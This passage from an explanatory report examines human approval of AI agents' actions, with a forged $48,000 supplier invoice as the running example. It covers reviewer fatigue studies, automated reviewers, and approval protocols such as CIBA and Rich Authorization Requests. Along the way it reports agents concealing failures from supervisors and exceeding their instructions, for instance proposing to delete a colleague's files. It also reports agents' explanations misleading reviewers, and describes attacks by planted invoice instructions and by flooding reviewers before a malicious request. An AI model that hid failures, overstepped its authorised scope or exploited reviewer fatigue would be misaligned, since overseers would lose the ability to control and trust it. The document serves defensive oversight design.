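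This risk rose from sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for applications built on language models to third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on research from thousands of real security incidents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, is more specific about which actions should wait. It asks organisations to define checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and limits set by users. Outlier behaviour would include a payment that breaks no rule but doesn't resemble anything the agent has done before. Once an agent has a good record, it is reasonable to relax checkpoints for errors such as misread totals, because past performance is some guide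 to those. But correctly paying a thousand honest invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will treat a forged one.

Holding an action for approval is only one option, and OpenAI's safeguards for Operator had three tiers. Operator asked for confirmation before actions that changed something in the world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. On some sensitive sites, including email services, it used a "watch mode" that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades, so it should have refused to send the $48,000 even with the finance manager watching. OpenAI trained its later agent to refuse transfers between financial accounts, which it did in only 89% of tests. Refusal suits a consumer product whose maker can't tell who is at the keyboard, but an accounts-payable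 agent has to be able to make payments.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context.

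The article does not require a person to approve each action in advance. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in areas such as law enforcement and border control where the requirement is disproportionate under other law.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set two later starting dates for the high-risk rules:

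- **2 December 2027** for systems whose intended use appears in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among the areas covered.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, for example as part of a lift or a toy.

The rules cover a system that was on the market before its compliance date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

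The Act classifies a system as "high-risk" by its purpose, whereas an approval checkpoint applies to one action at a time. According to draft European Commission guidelines, a system is high-risk under Annex III if it falls into one of the listed use cases. Paying suppliers is not one of them, so Article 14 probably won't cover the accounts-payable agent, however large the payment. An agent that screens job applicants is much more likely to be covered, even though rejecting an application moves no money.

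### How more requests can stop less harm

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells developers that holding every action for human approval is a common mistake, because reviewers grow tired and approve without scrutiny. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tried to work out the balance between holding too many actions and too few.

Turan, an independent researcher, built software called a guard that either lets a coding agent's action run or escalates it to a person. Turan wrote 125 test actions, such as installing a package, deploying code and deleting a folder, and made most of them hard to judge. The set includes 54 ambiguous actions, 23 that are disguised or openly hostile, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. Turan personally labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the rest a risk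 score from 0 to 100.

The first experiment assumed a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Turan set a penalty of 50 for running an action that should have been blocked, 5 for running one that needed approval without asking, and 1 for asking unnecessarily. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything, because the guard could catch every dangerous action only by asking about practically every safe one too. This result depends partly on the penalties, which Turan chose. A stronger scoring model improved the guard only modestly.

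Turan then examined whether "dangerous" has a settled meaning. Three reviewers labelled the same actions, and Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance:

```text
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Turan's reviewers scored 0.52, about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, that score would mean they agreed about 71% of the time. The most relaxed reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

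These reviewers were a language model playing three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from instructions that told the model to disagree, and the figure can't predict how often two finance managers would differ. Turan also excludes cases where the correct answer eventually becomes known, such as banking fraud. The company will usually learn whether an invoice was forged, so it can test its guard against known forgeries instead of reviewers' opinions.

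The main experiment replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. Turan assumed that the chance of catching a dangerous action, `r`, depends on the number of requests already reviewed, `n`, and on the reviewer's capacity, `C`:

```text
r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it or because the reviewer was too tired to stop it. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find what share of actions it should escalate so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

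| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at the best share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking the reviewer to approve every action let more dangerous actions through than asking about roughly two thirds of all actions. Each request leaves the reviewer with less attention for later ones, so asking about a harmless action makes them slightly less likely to catch the next dangerous one, without making anything safer.

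A simpler calculation makes the trade-off easier to see, using illustrative numbers that don't come from Turan's simulation or any real company. Suppose a company's agents propose 10 harmful actions in a day among many harmless ones.

| | Guard that escalates 20 requests | Guard that escalates 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among the requests | 8 | 10 |
| Share of them that the reviewer catches | 90% | 40% |
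| Harmful actions stopped | 7.2 | 4 |

The second guard sends the reviewer 25% more harmful actions, but the reviewer's catch rate falls by more than half. The tired reviewer would have to catch 72% of them to match the result with the first guard. The result also depends on how well the first guard chooses. If 500 actions were the whole day's work and the guard picked 20 at random, it would include 0.4 harmful actions on average, and asking about all 500 would be the better policy despite the fatigue. A company that cuts the number of requests without a reliable way of ranking them may let more harm through.

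Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with the reviewer's capacity set at 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after only 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 the reviewer was just as exhausted. The zero rate assumes that the malicious action still scores high enough to reach the reviewer under the more relaxed threshold. A fraudster could use this tactic against the payment agent by sending dozens of small, plausible invoices on the morning of the large forged one.

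Turan acknowledges the work's limits. Earlier researchers had studied tired reviewers and floods of alerts, and all the experiments use the same 125 actions. Most importantly, no human reviewed any of the actions. The finding that too many requests reduce safety follows from the assumption that reviewers get steadily worse, and the formula's numbers don't come from observations of people. Turan also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at the start of the day, which isn't true of real reviewers.

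The best shares in the table are no guide for other companies either. Two thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous by his labels, so a guard that escalated two thirds of them was not especially selective. Most of those actions only needed a person's approval, so the percentages don't measure actual harm. In an accounts department where one invoice in a thousand is forged, the best share could be far lower. The guard also scores each action separately, so it would miss the combination of a changed bank account and a routine payment. Turan leaves such sequences to other research.

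A company also has more options than Turan's guard, which must either run an action or ask about it immediately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load, with a separate limit for each level of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. An invoice due in ten days can wait until tomorrow, when the manager is fresh. To set the limit, the company needs its own data instead of Turan's assumed curve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

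## Do human reviewers catch the actions they should stop?

Turan's simulated reviewer made no mistakes at the start of the day and got worse only through fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues expect real reviewers to do worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem as an "irony of automation". As a machine does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the machine fails.

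Mitchell and colleagues partly blame the user's dual role, since the person who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes also wants the task finished. A clerk who asks the payment agent to clear forty invoices before lunch has a reason to press "approve" each time it stops. To review the actions properly, the clerk would have to judge each step as an expert, keep the agent's plan and earlier actions in mind, and foresee what might go wrong. The paper recommends assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. A company can do that for large payments, but it can hardly do so for every command an agent runs on a programmer's own laptop.

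Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to approving agents' actions as they learned to judge search results. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a running plan. Their paper reports no new data, and some of the research it reviews concerns other activities, such as writing essays or controlling unmanned vehicles. A few experiments have now tested approval prompts directly, and they provide better evidence.

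### Catching a known danger

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it changed files or ran commands. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a flawless reviewer would still accept 99.9% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to show people a known danger and count how many stop it.

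Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and some of the drop may be because testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50.

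Anthropic published the experiment to justify a new default setting that replaces most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs. But the catch rate was below one in seven, so human review would still look unreliable even if the true rate were considerably higher.

A better-known figure, that people miss about a third of dangerous commands, comes from a browser game. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs, in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did it by refusing nearly everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved every prompt. The game's developer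 says that it isn't an academic study and that threats made up about 34% of the commands, far more than in ordinary work.

People outside the software industry did about as well in a simulation of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a scripted assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these. They may have been happy with some of the ones they allowed. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

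| Test | Reviewers | How common the unwanted actions were | Share that reviewers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,053 paid testers | One in each session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev's game | Players in 40,000 runs | About 34% of commands | About two thirds |
| Yan's simulation | 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

Reviewers did much better where unwanted actions were common, though the tests differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The players also knew they were looking for threats. An accounts department is more like Anthropic's experiment, because a manager may approve hundreds of honest invoices before a forged one arrives. But a manager who is responsible for the company's money has more reason to check than a tester in a disposable environment.

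### Why people approve

Habit seems to account for much of this, and knowing the risks doesn't reliably break the habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey covered seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote.

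Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% reported approving without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many prompts they click through. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types. These findings are self-reported, and skimming a routine request can be sensible. They still suggest that training on the dangers of agents would not do much by itself.

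Time pressure adds to the problem of habit. In the browser game, players improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end of a run. Time was running out by then, so haste, tiredness or both could explain the decline. At work, a developer may face hundreds of prompts in a session and decide to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts.

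A reviewer who does stop to look may trust the agent too much. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people agree with a machine's decision more readily if they see it before making their own. An approval prompt nearly always shows the agent's decision first. The finance manager sees that the agent has proposed paying $48,000, and then considers whether the company should. Mitchell and colleagues also review earlier studies in which people treated fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate.

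Even a suspicious reviewer can't judge other requests, because the prompt doesn't include the necessary information. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. The most-missed threat in the game, `npm run analyze`, also didn't show what code it would run, and players approved it 64.7% of the time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company can't expect an office worker to judge a line of shell code, so its product for general office work relies on a fixed boundary around the agent. A payment request is much easier to read, but the manager still can't tell from an account number whether the account belongs to the supplier.

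The reviewer may then rely on the explanation given by the agent, which is the party under review. Researchers have found that agents sometimes conceal their failures from their supervisors. An honest agent can also give a convincing explanation that is wrong. When Anthropic built its automated reviewer, it removed the agent's own messages so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A test version that included those messages and the results of tool calls was worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. That test concerned a model, but a hurried person reading the same explanation has no obvious protection against being misled by it.

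Mitchell and colleagues worry that these failures could reinforce one another. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's click counts as a positive rating of whatever the agent wrote. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less attentive. They infer this risk from known effects of training on human feedback and don't document a case of it at approval prompts.

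### Does auto-approval show trust or inattention?

As people gain experience with agents, many stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.)

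Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The slow rise is consistent with trust growing gradually, and there is some evidence that this trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Errors also tend to be recoverable. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic's model judged only 0.8% to be irreversible.

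Approval prompts are also only one part of how experienced developers oversee agents. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. A developer who restricts an agent to a copy of the code and checks the result can skip the prompts and still oversee its work.

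The survey by Wu and colleagues points to a less reassuring conclusion. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not add more safeguards to compensate. They also tended to approve more actions without close review, particularly if they gave the agent a free hand in planning or security work. Interruptions are also weak evidence that users are watching for danger. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Users who no longer get prompts also can't reject an action at one, so their objections would now appear as interruptions even if they were no more watchful than before.

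Similarly, by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule in their settings files that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking. In practice, such a rule allows almost anything. Few people would choose it after weighing the risk of each command, so these users more likely wanted the prompts to stop.

Each explanation is probably true of some users, but the usage data can't separate the two because Anthropic measured what people clicked, not whether they caught harmful actions. The figures also compare users with different levels of experience, and those who reached 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it. The distinction matters less for payment agents than for coding agents, because a developer who interrupts a bad edit can restore the old file, while a manager who interrupts a real-time payment is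 usually too late.

### Giving reviewers something they can judge

Holloran's advice to show reviewers the tool's real arguments is sound, but the experiments show it isn't enough. Anthropic's testers saw the text of the dangerous command, and 86% approved it. In the game, a log just above the prompt showed that the `npm run analyze` script sent data to an outside server. The players who approved the script either hadn't read the log or hadn't understood it.

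Showing reviewers the effect of an action looks more promising. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which display the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to wave through four of the riskier types of action. That is only an association, since careful developers may simply do both. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests the idea more directly, using automated approvers. It gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, and can be harmless in one folder but destructive in another. Approvers that judged commands by their text blocked dangerous commands and their safe counterparts alike. Judging predicted effects reduced the harm but not the needless blocking. Running the command first and judging its observed effects reduced both.

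Nobody can do a trial run of a bank transfer, but ordinary software can work out much of what the manager needs to know, such as that the account number changed on Tuesday or that the company paid an invoice for the same amount last week. We can only guess whether showing these facts in the payment prompt would help managers catch more of the payments they should stop.

Another proposal is to have a person approve the agent's whole plan once and then let it work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, gives the coding agent Devin as an example. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people take plans more seriously. However, users often reject a plan just because they would have done the task differently, so the 39% doesn't establish that they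 notice dangers in plans.

An agent also writes its plan before it has read everything it will act on. Suppose the manager approves "pay the twelve invoices in the mailbox", and the ninth invoice contains planted instructions to use a new account. The approved plan doesn't include that account. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Approving a plan could therefore replace many small decisions about direction, but something else still has to check each payment against the plan.

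Mitchell and colleagues suggest changing the reviewer's routine as well as the screen. A reviewer can record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which guards against anchoring. For the payment agent, the manager might see the invoice and the supplier's record first and enter the account and amount to pay. Software would then compare those entries with the agent's proposal. The drawback is that the manager does part of the work the company bought the agent to do. The paper also notes early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI in this way. This routine makes the most sense for a few large payments.

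### Asking less often

Standing permissions are meant to save reviewers' attention by letting them decide in advance about a whole class of actions, but they weakened protection in a test by Yan. The 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per participant, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who were asked about every action.

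The rules mostly failed because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decisions for later. They then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that came back to them, compared with 40% in the group without rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The rules may have made participants feel protected, though the experiment can't confirm that. Some participants also joined after Yan had stopped assigning people to groups at random. The rules had no expiry date, so the result doesn't show whether a permission that expires after an hour would work better. An expiry time would limit the damage from a bad permission, but it wouldn't help people decide what to permit.

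Sandboxing reduces approval requests without anyone having to write rules. A sandbox is an enclosed environment in which the agent can work freely but can't reach files or networks outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, although an administrator has to set the boundary correctly. The accounts-payable agent could read invoices and draft payments inside a sandbox. Making a payment, its riskiest action, requires access outside the sandbox, so it would still need a decision on whether to allow it.

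Both Anthropic and OpenAI now give most such decisions to a second model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted a person for each of those 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

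Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands as its 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of them. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this still lets 11% through. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer.

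The miss rate is higher when the danger is less obvious. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the risk but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who already reviews every action carefully.

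An independent test found much larger failures of this kind. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services. The automated reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed, and using stronger models didn't consistently help. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's.

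The reviewers had little chance of catching most of the 143 excessive actions, because 132 of them broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues gave the reviewers a statement of the permitted scope, such as the environment and owner of the files, the miss rate fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents received the statement at the start, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 new runs.

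This explains much of the difference from Anthropic's 89%, which concerned obviously dangerous commands. A $48,000 payment is not obviously dangerous, and whether it is allowed depends on what the company has decided. An instruction to "clear this month's invoices" doesn't give an automated reviewer enough information to judge that. If the company states that the agent may pay only registered suppliers, at the account on file, for invoices that match an order, the reviewer can check the payment against those rules, and the payment tool's own code can do much of the checking.

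Sending people only the doubtful actions may not make them review more carefully. For a third group of Yan's participants, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participants for review. The 44 people in this group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18. An 18-action session is probably too short for fatigue to build up, so the test may understate the benefit of fewer prompts over a working week.

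Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits its experiment only if a careful expert with a few important requests does far better than a paid tester clicking through dozens. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. A company could measure how well its own accounts department catches mistakes by planting known errors, much as airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of threats onto X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break or retraining for reviewers who miss the errors. They also caution that such testing is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

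## How can an approval prove that a particular person authorised a particular action?

The software that sends the money can't observe whether a finance manager checked the $48,000 invoice carefully. It only receives a message marking the payment as approved. In many agent systems the message contains little more than the value `true`, and it looks the same whether it came from the manager, a colleague at the manager's unlocked laptop, or a faulty program.

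According to Microsoft, the yes or no in its Agent Framework reaches the agent in a new message with the user's role. The meaning of a click also depends on the surrounding application. A developer guide on git.cynarski.dev warns that a click does nothing, and no error appears, if the screen sends a field called "approved" and the server looks for one called "accepted".

### What Foundry leaves to the developer

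Bertram proposes three tests for a real approval checkpoint: whether the run stopped before the tool ran and stayed stopped through restarts, whether a named person with a Microsoft Entra identity made the decision, and whether a record shows what that person saw. In Bertram's reading of Microsoft's documentation on 9 November 2026, Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service provides for the first but has no approver role or approval record, so developers have to provide for the other two themselves.

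In the samples in Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*, the reply to an approval request contains the request's ID and a true-or-false value, with no field for the approver. In the code comments, Microsoft tells developers to build their own approval screen and policy for production. It also advises them to log approvals.

Microsoft describes four main Foundry roles, which cover building agents, managing projects and resources, and assigning roles to others. None is for approving actions. Bertram gives Foundry User as the minimum documented role for an approver, but it also lets its holder build agents in the project. A narrower role, Foundry Agent Consumer, lets its holder only interact with agents. Neither role seems to separate using an agent from approving its actions, because the samples send an approval through the same call as any other input.

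Shared keys are a bigger problem because Foundry checks roles only when the caller signs in through Entra. A caller with the resource's key gets full access. Anyone who found the key could approve the $48,000, and the company could not tell from the key who had done it. Bertram therefore advises turning off key authentication before building anything else. The change can take minutes or hours to reach the gateway that checks keys, so an administrator should send a request with the old key and confirm that Foundry rejects it.

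Foundry changes quickly, and Brady lists a "Decisions API" among October's additions, so developers should check whether newer features cover part of this work before they build it themselves. Microsoft also has some of the missing parts in other products. One of its training modules teaches developers to send agents' requests to reviewers through Power Automate and Teams, with audit records for regulated companies. Some other frameworks store approvals by default. Agno's *Enforce human approval gates in agentic workflows* (2026) describes a setting that pauses an action, writes a pending record to the developer's database and records the decision. The reliability of that record depends on how well the application checks who answered.

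### Approving in the chat or on another device

The simplest place to ask for approval is the conversation with the agent. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) describes this for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents without much code. The builder marks a tool as needing approval, and a request then appears in Teams or wherever people use the agent. The person can approve the call, give approval for the session, or deny the call. As of 1 September, Microsoft listed the feature as in development.

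In-chat approval suits a clerk who asked for the action and is allowed to authorise it. The chat service has already signed the clerk in, so the application can record the clerk's name. Among its own products, AWS similarly recommends the confirmation built into Bedrock Agents when the application's user is also the approver, and a separate workflow service when someone else reviews the request.

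The chat is a weaker place to approve a large payment. Anyone who has taken over the clerk's session can both request the payment and approve it. The agent also writes in the same window, so planted instructions can influence the text around the button. A manager who chooses "Approve for the session" may also be agreeing to payments that the agent hasn't proposed yet.

Out-of-band approval addresses the first two problems by asking the approver over a separate channel that the agent does not control, such as the approver's phone. An attacker then needs the phone as well as the session. The channel must also authenticate the person and return the answer in a form that the payment service can check.

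### The $48,000 payment through CIBA

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard that lets software ask for a person's approval on another device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines it for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body. CIBA is not an RFC, though some summaries call it one. RFCs are a separate series that includes the Internet Engineering Task Force's internet standards.

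In an ordinary web login, an application sends the user's browser to an identity provider, which authenticates the user and sends the browser back. CIBA is for situations where this redirect doesn't work. In the specification's examples, a bank teller needs to authenticate a customer, and a shopper uses a phone to authorise a payment at a till. The person approving may have no control over the machine that sends the request, just as a finance manager may have no control over the server where an agent runs.

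The agent's software starts by contacting the identity provider directly, which is the "backchannel" in the name. It proves its own identity with its stored credentials and sends a request like this:

```text
POST /bc-authorize

scope            = openid payments:send
login_hint       = finance.manager@example.com
binding_message  = Pay 48000 USD invoice 1182
requested_expiry = 3600
```

The `scope` field lists the permissions that the software wants, and `login_hint` identifies the person to ask. The operators should set the approver in the software's configuration, so that the model can't choose someone more likely to approve. The provider displays the `binding_message` to the manager. The software uses the last field to request a one-hour limit for the answer, though the provider can choose a different limit.

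The provider replies immediately, before the manager has seen anything:

```json
{
  "auth_req_id": "f3a9c27e-58d1-4b06-9e42-7c1d80b6a5f4",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "interval": 5
}
```

The `auth_req_id` identifies this request and must be too long and random to guess. The provider then contacts the manager, typically through an app on the manager's phone. The manager authenticates, reads the message and approves or refuses. Meanwhile, the agent's software polls the provider, repeatedly checking for the result. It must present the `auth_req_id` each time and wait at least `interval` seconds between attempts.

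| Provider's answer | Meaning | What the agent's software does |
|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | The manager hasn't finished | Asks again after the interval |
| `slow_down` | The request is still pending, but the software is asking too often | Adds at least five seconds to the interval |
| `access_denied` | The manager refused | Doesn't pay |
| `expired_token` | Nobody approved in time | Doesn't pay, and makes a new request if the payment is still due |
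| An access token and an ID token | The manager authenticated and approved | Presents the access token to the payment service |

The ID token is a signed statement from the provider identifying the person who authenticated. It is better evidence than a `true` value because the agent's software cannot forge the provider's signature. The provider also checks that the software redeeming the `auth_req_id` is the software that made the request.

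The software can poll the provider for the result, or the provider can notify the software when an answer is ready or send it the tokens directly. In all three cases, the agent's framework can save its state and stop while the manager decides. The provider may not keep a request open overnight, so if the invoice arrives at two in the morning, the company might prefer to hold the payment in the framework and start the CIBA request at eight.

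CIBA's binding message does not fully suit an unattended agent. The specification intends the message to link two screens. For example, a shopper who sees the same short code on the till and on their phone knows that the request came from that till. An overnight agent has no first screen for the manager to look at, so developers use the message to describe the action. Similarly, ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, requires a binding message for at least one type of request and uses it to state the request's purpose. However, the specification recommends a short message in plain characters, and the agent's software writes it. The message also does not limit what the resulting token can be used for, so the manager could approve "Pay 48000 USD invoice 1182" and the software could use the token for another payment.

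CIBA's protection against unwanted requests also works poorly for unattended agents. Someone who knows the manager's email address could trigger repeated prompts on the manager's phone, hoping the manager eventually accepts one. A provider can prevent this by requiring a user code, a secret that the manager gives to the software for each request. The software must not store the code, so an agent working alone at night cannot supply it. The company would instead have to restrict which programs can send requests to the manager, and how many.

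### Putting the payee and amount in the request

The permission `payments:send` doesn't specify who receives the money or how much. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth 2.0 published as RFC 9396, lets software describe the permission it wants as structured data. The description goes in a field called `authorization_details`, which might look like this for the example payment:

```json
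[{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "supplier": "Northgate Paper",
  "account": "GB00EXMP00000012344471",
  "amount": "48000.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "invoice": "1182"
}]
```

The standard defines the outer format and requires a `type` field. Whoever defines the type, usually the operator of the service, decides which other fields it has.

An identity provider can show these details to the manager, so that the prompt names the supplier and the sum. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* gives the example of a prompt to approve a $50 payment to a named company instead of a generic request. The provider can also attach the approved details to the access token. When the agent asks the payment service to send money, the service compares the payment with the approved details and refuses if the account or amount differs.

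A developer can easily lose this protection without noticing. CIBA requires providers to ignore request fields they don't recognise. If a provider supports CIBA but not Rich Authorization Requests, it will discard the payee and amount without reporting an error, ask the manager to approve the short message, and issue a token for `payments:send` in general. The agent's software should therefore check that the details come back with the token. More importantly, the payment service should refuse a token that lacks them, since the agent's software may have failed.

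Structured details also can't prove that the request is legitimate. If a forged invoice pairs a real supplier with a thief's account, the token will permit a payment to the thief. The prompt therefore needs to include facts from the company's own supplier records, not only the details that the agent's software filled in.

### Making the approval fit one payment

A company whose provider doesn't support Rich Authorization Requests can tie an approval to an action in its own software. Lecture slides from UT Austin demonstrate this with an agent that does administrative work for a university course. The slides treat whether the agent may request an action as separate from whether a human accepted that exact action. To confirm the human's acceptance, the software computes a digest of the proposal and checks the approval against it.

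A digest is a short string calculated from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different string. When a person approves a proposal, the software stores the proposal's digest. Before the action runs, the software calculates the digest again from the arguments it is about to use, and refuses to run the action if the two digests differ.

The method covers only what the developer puts in the proposal. In the UT Austin example, the agent proposes to publish a make-up quiz, and the proposal contains the course, the students, the opening and closing times, and a separate digest of the questions. Without that last item, somebody could replace the questions after approval and every remaining field would still match. A payment proposal should likewise include a digest of the invoice file:

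```text
proposal:
    supplier, account, amount, currency, invoice number
    digest of the invoice file

approval record:
    approval ID
    digest of the proposal
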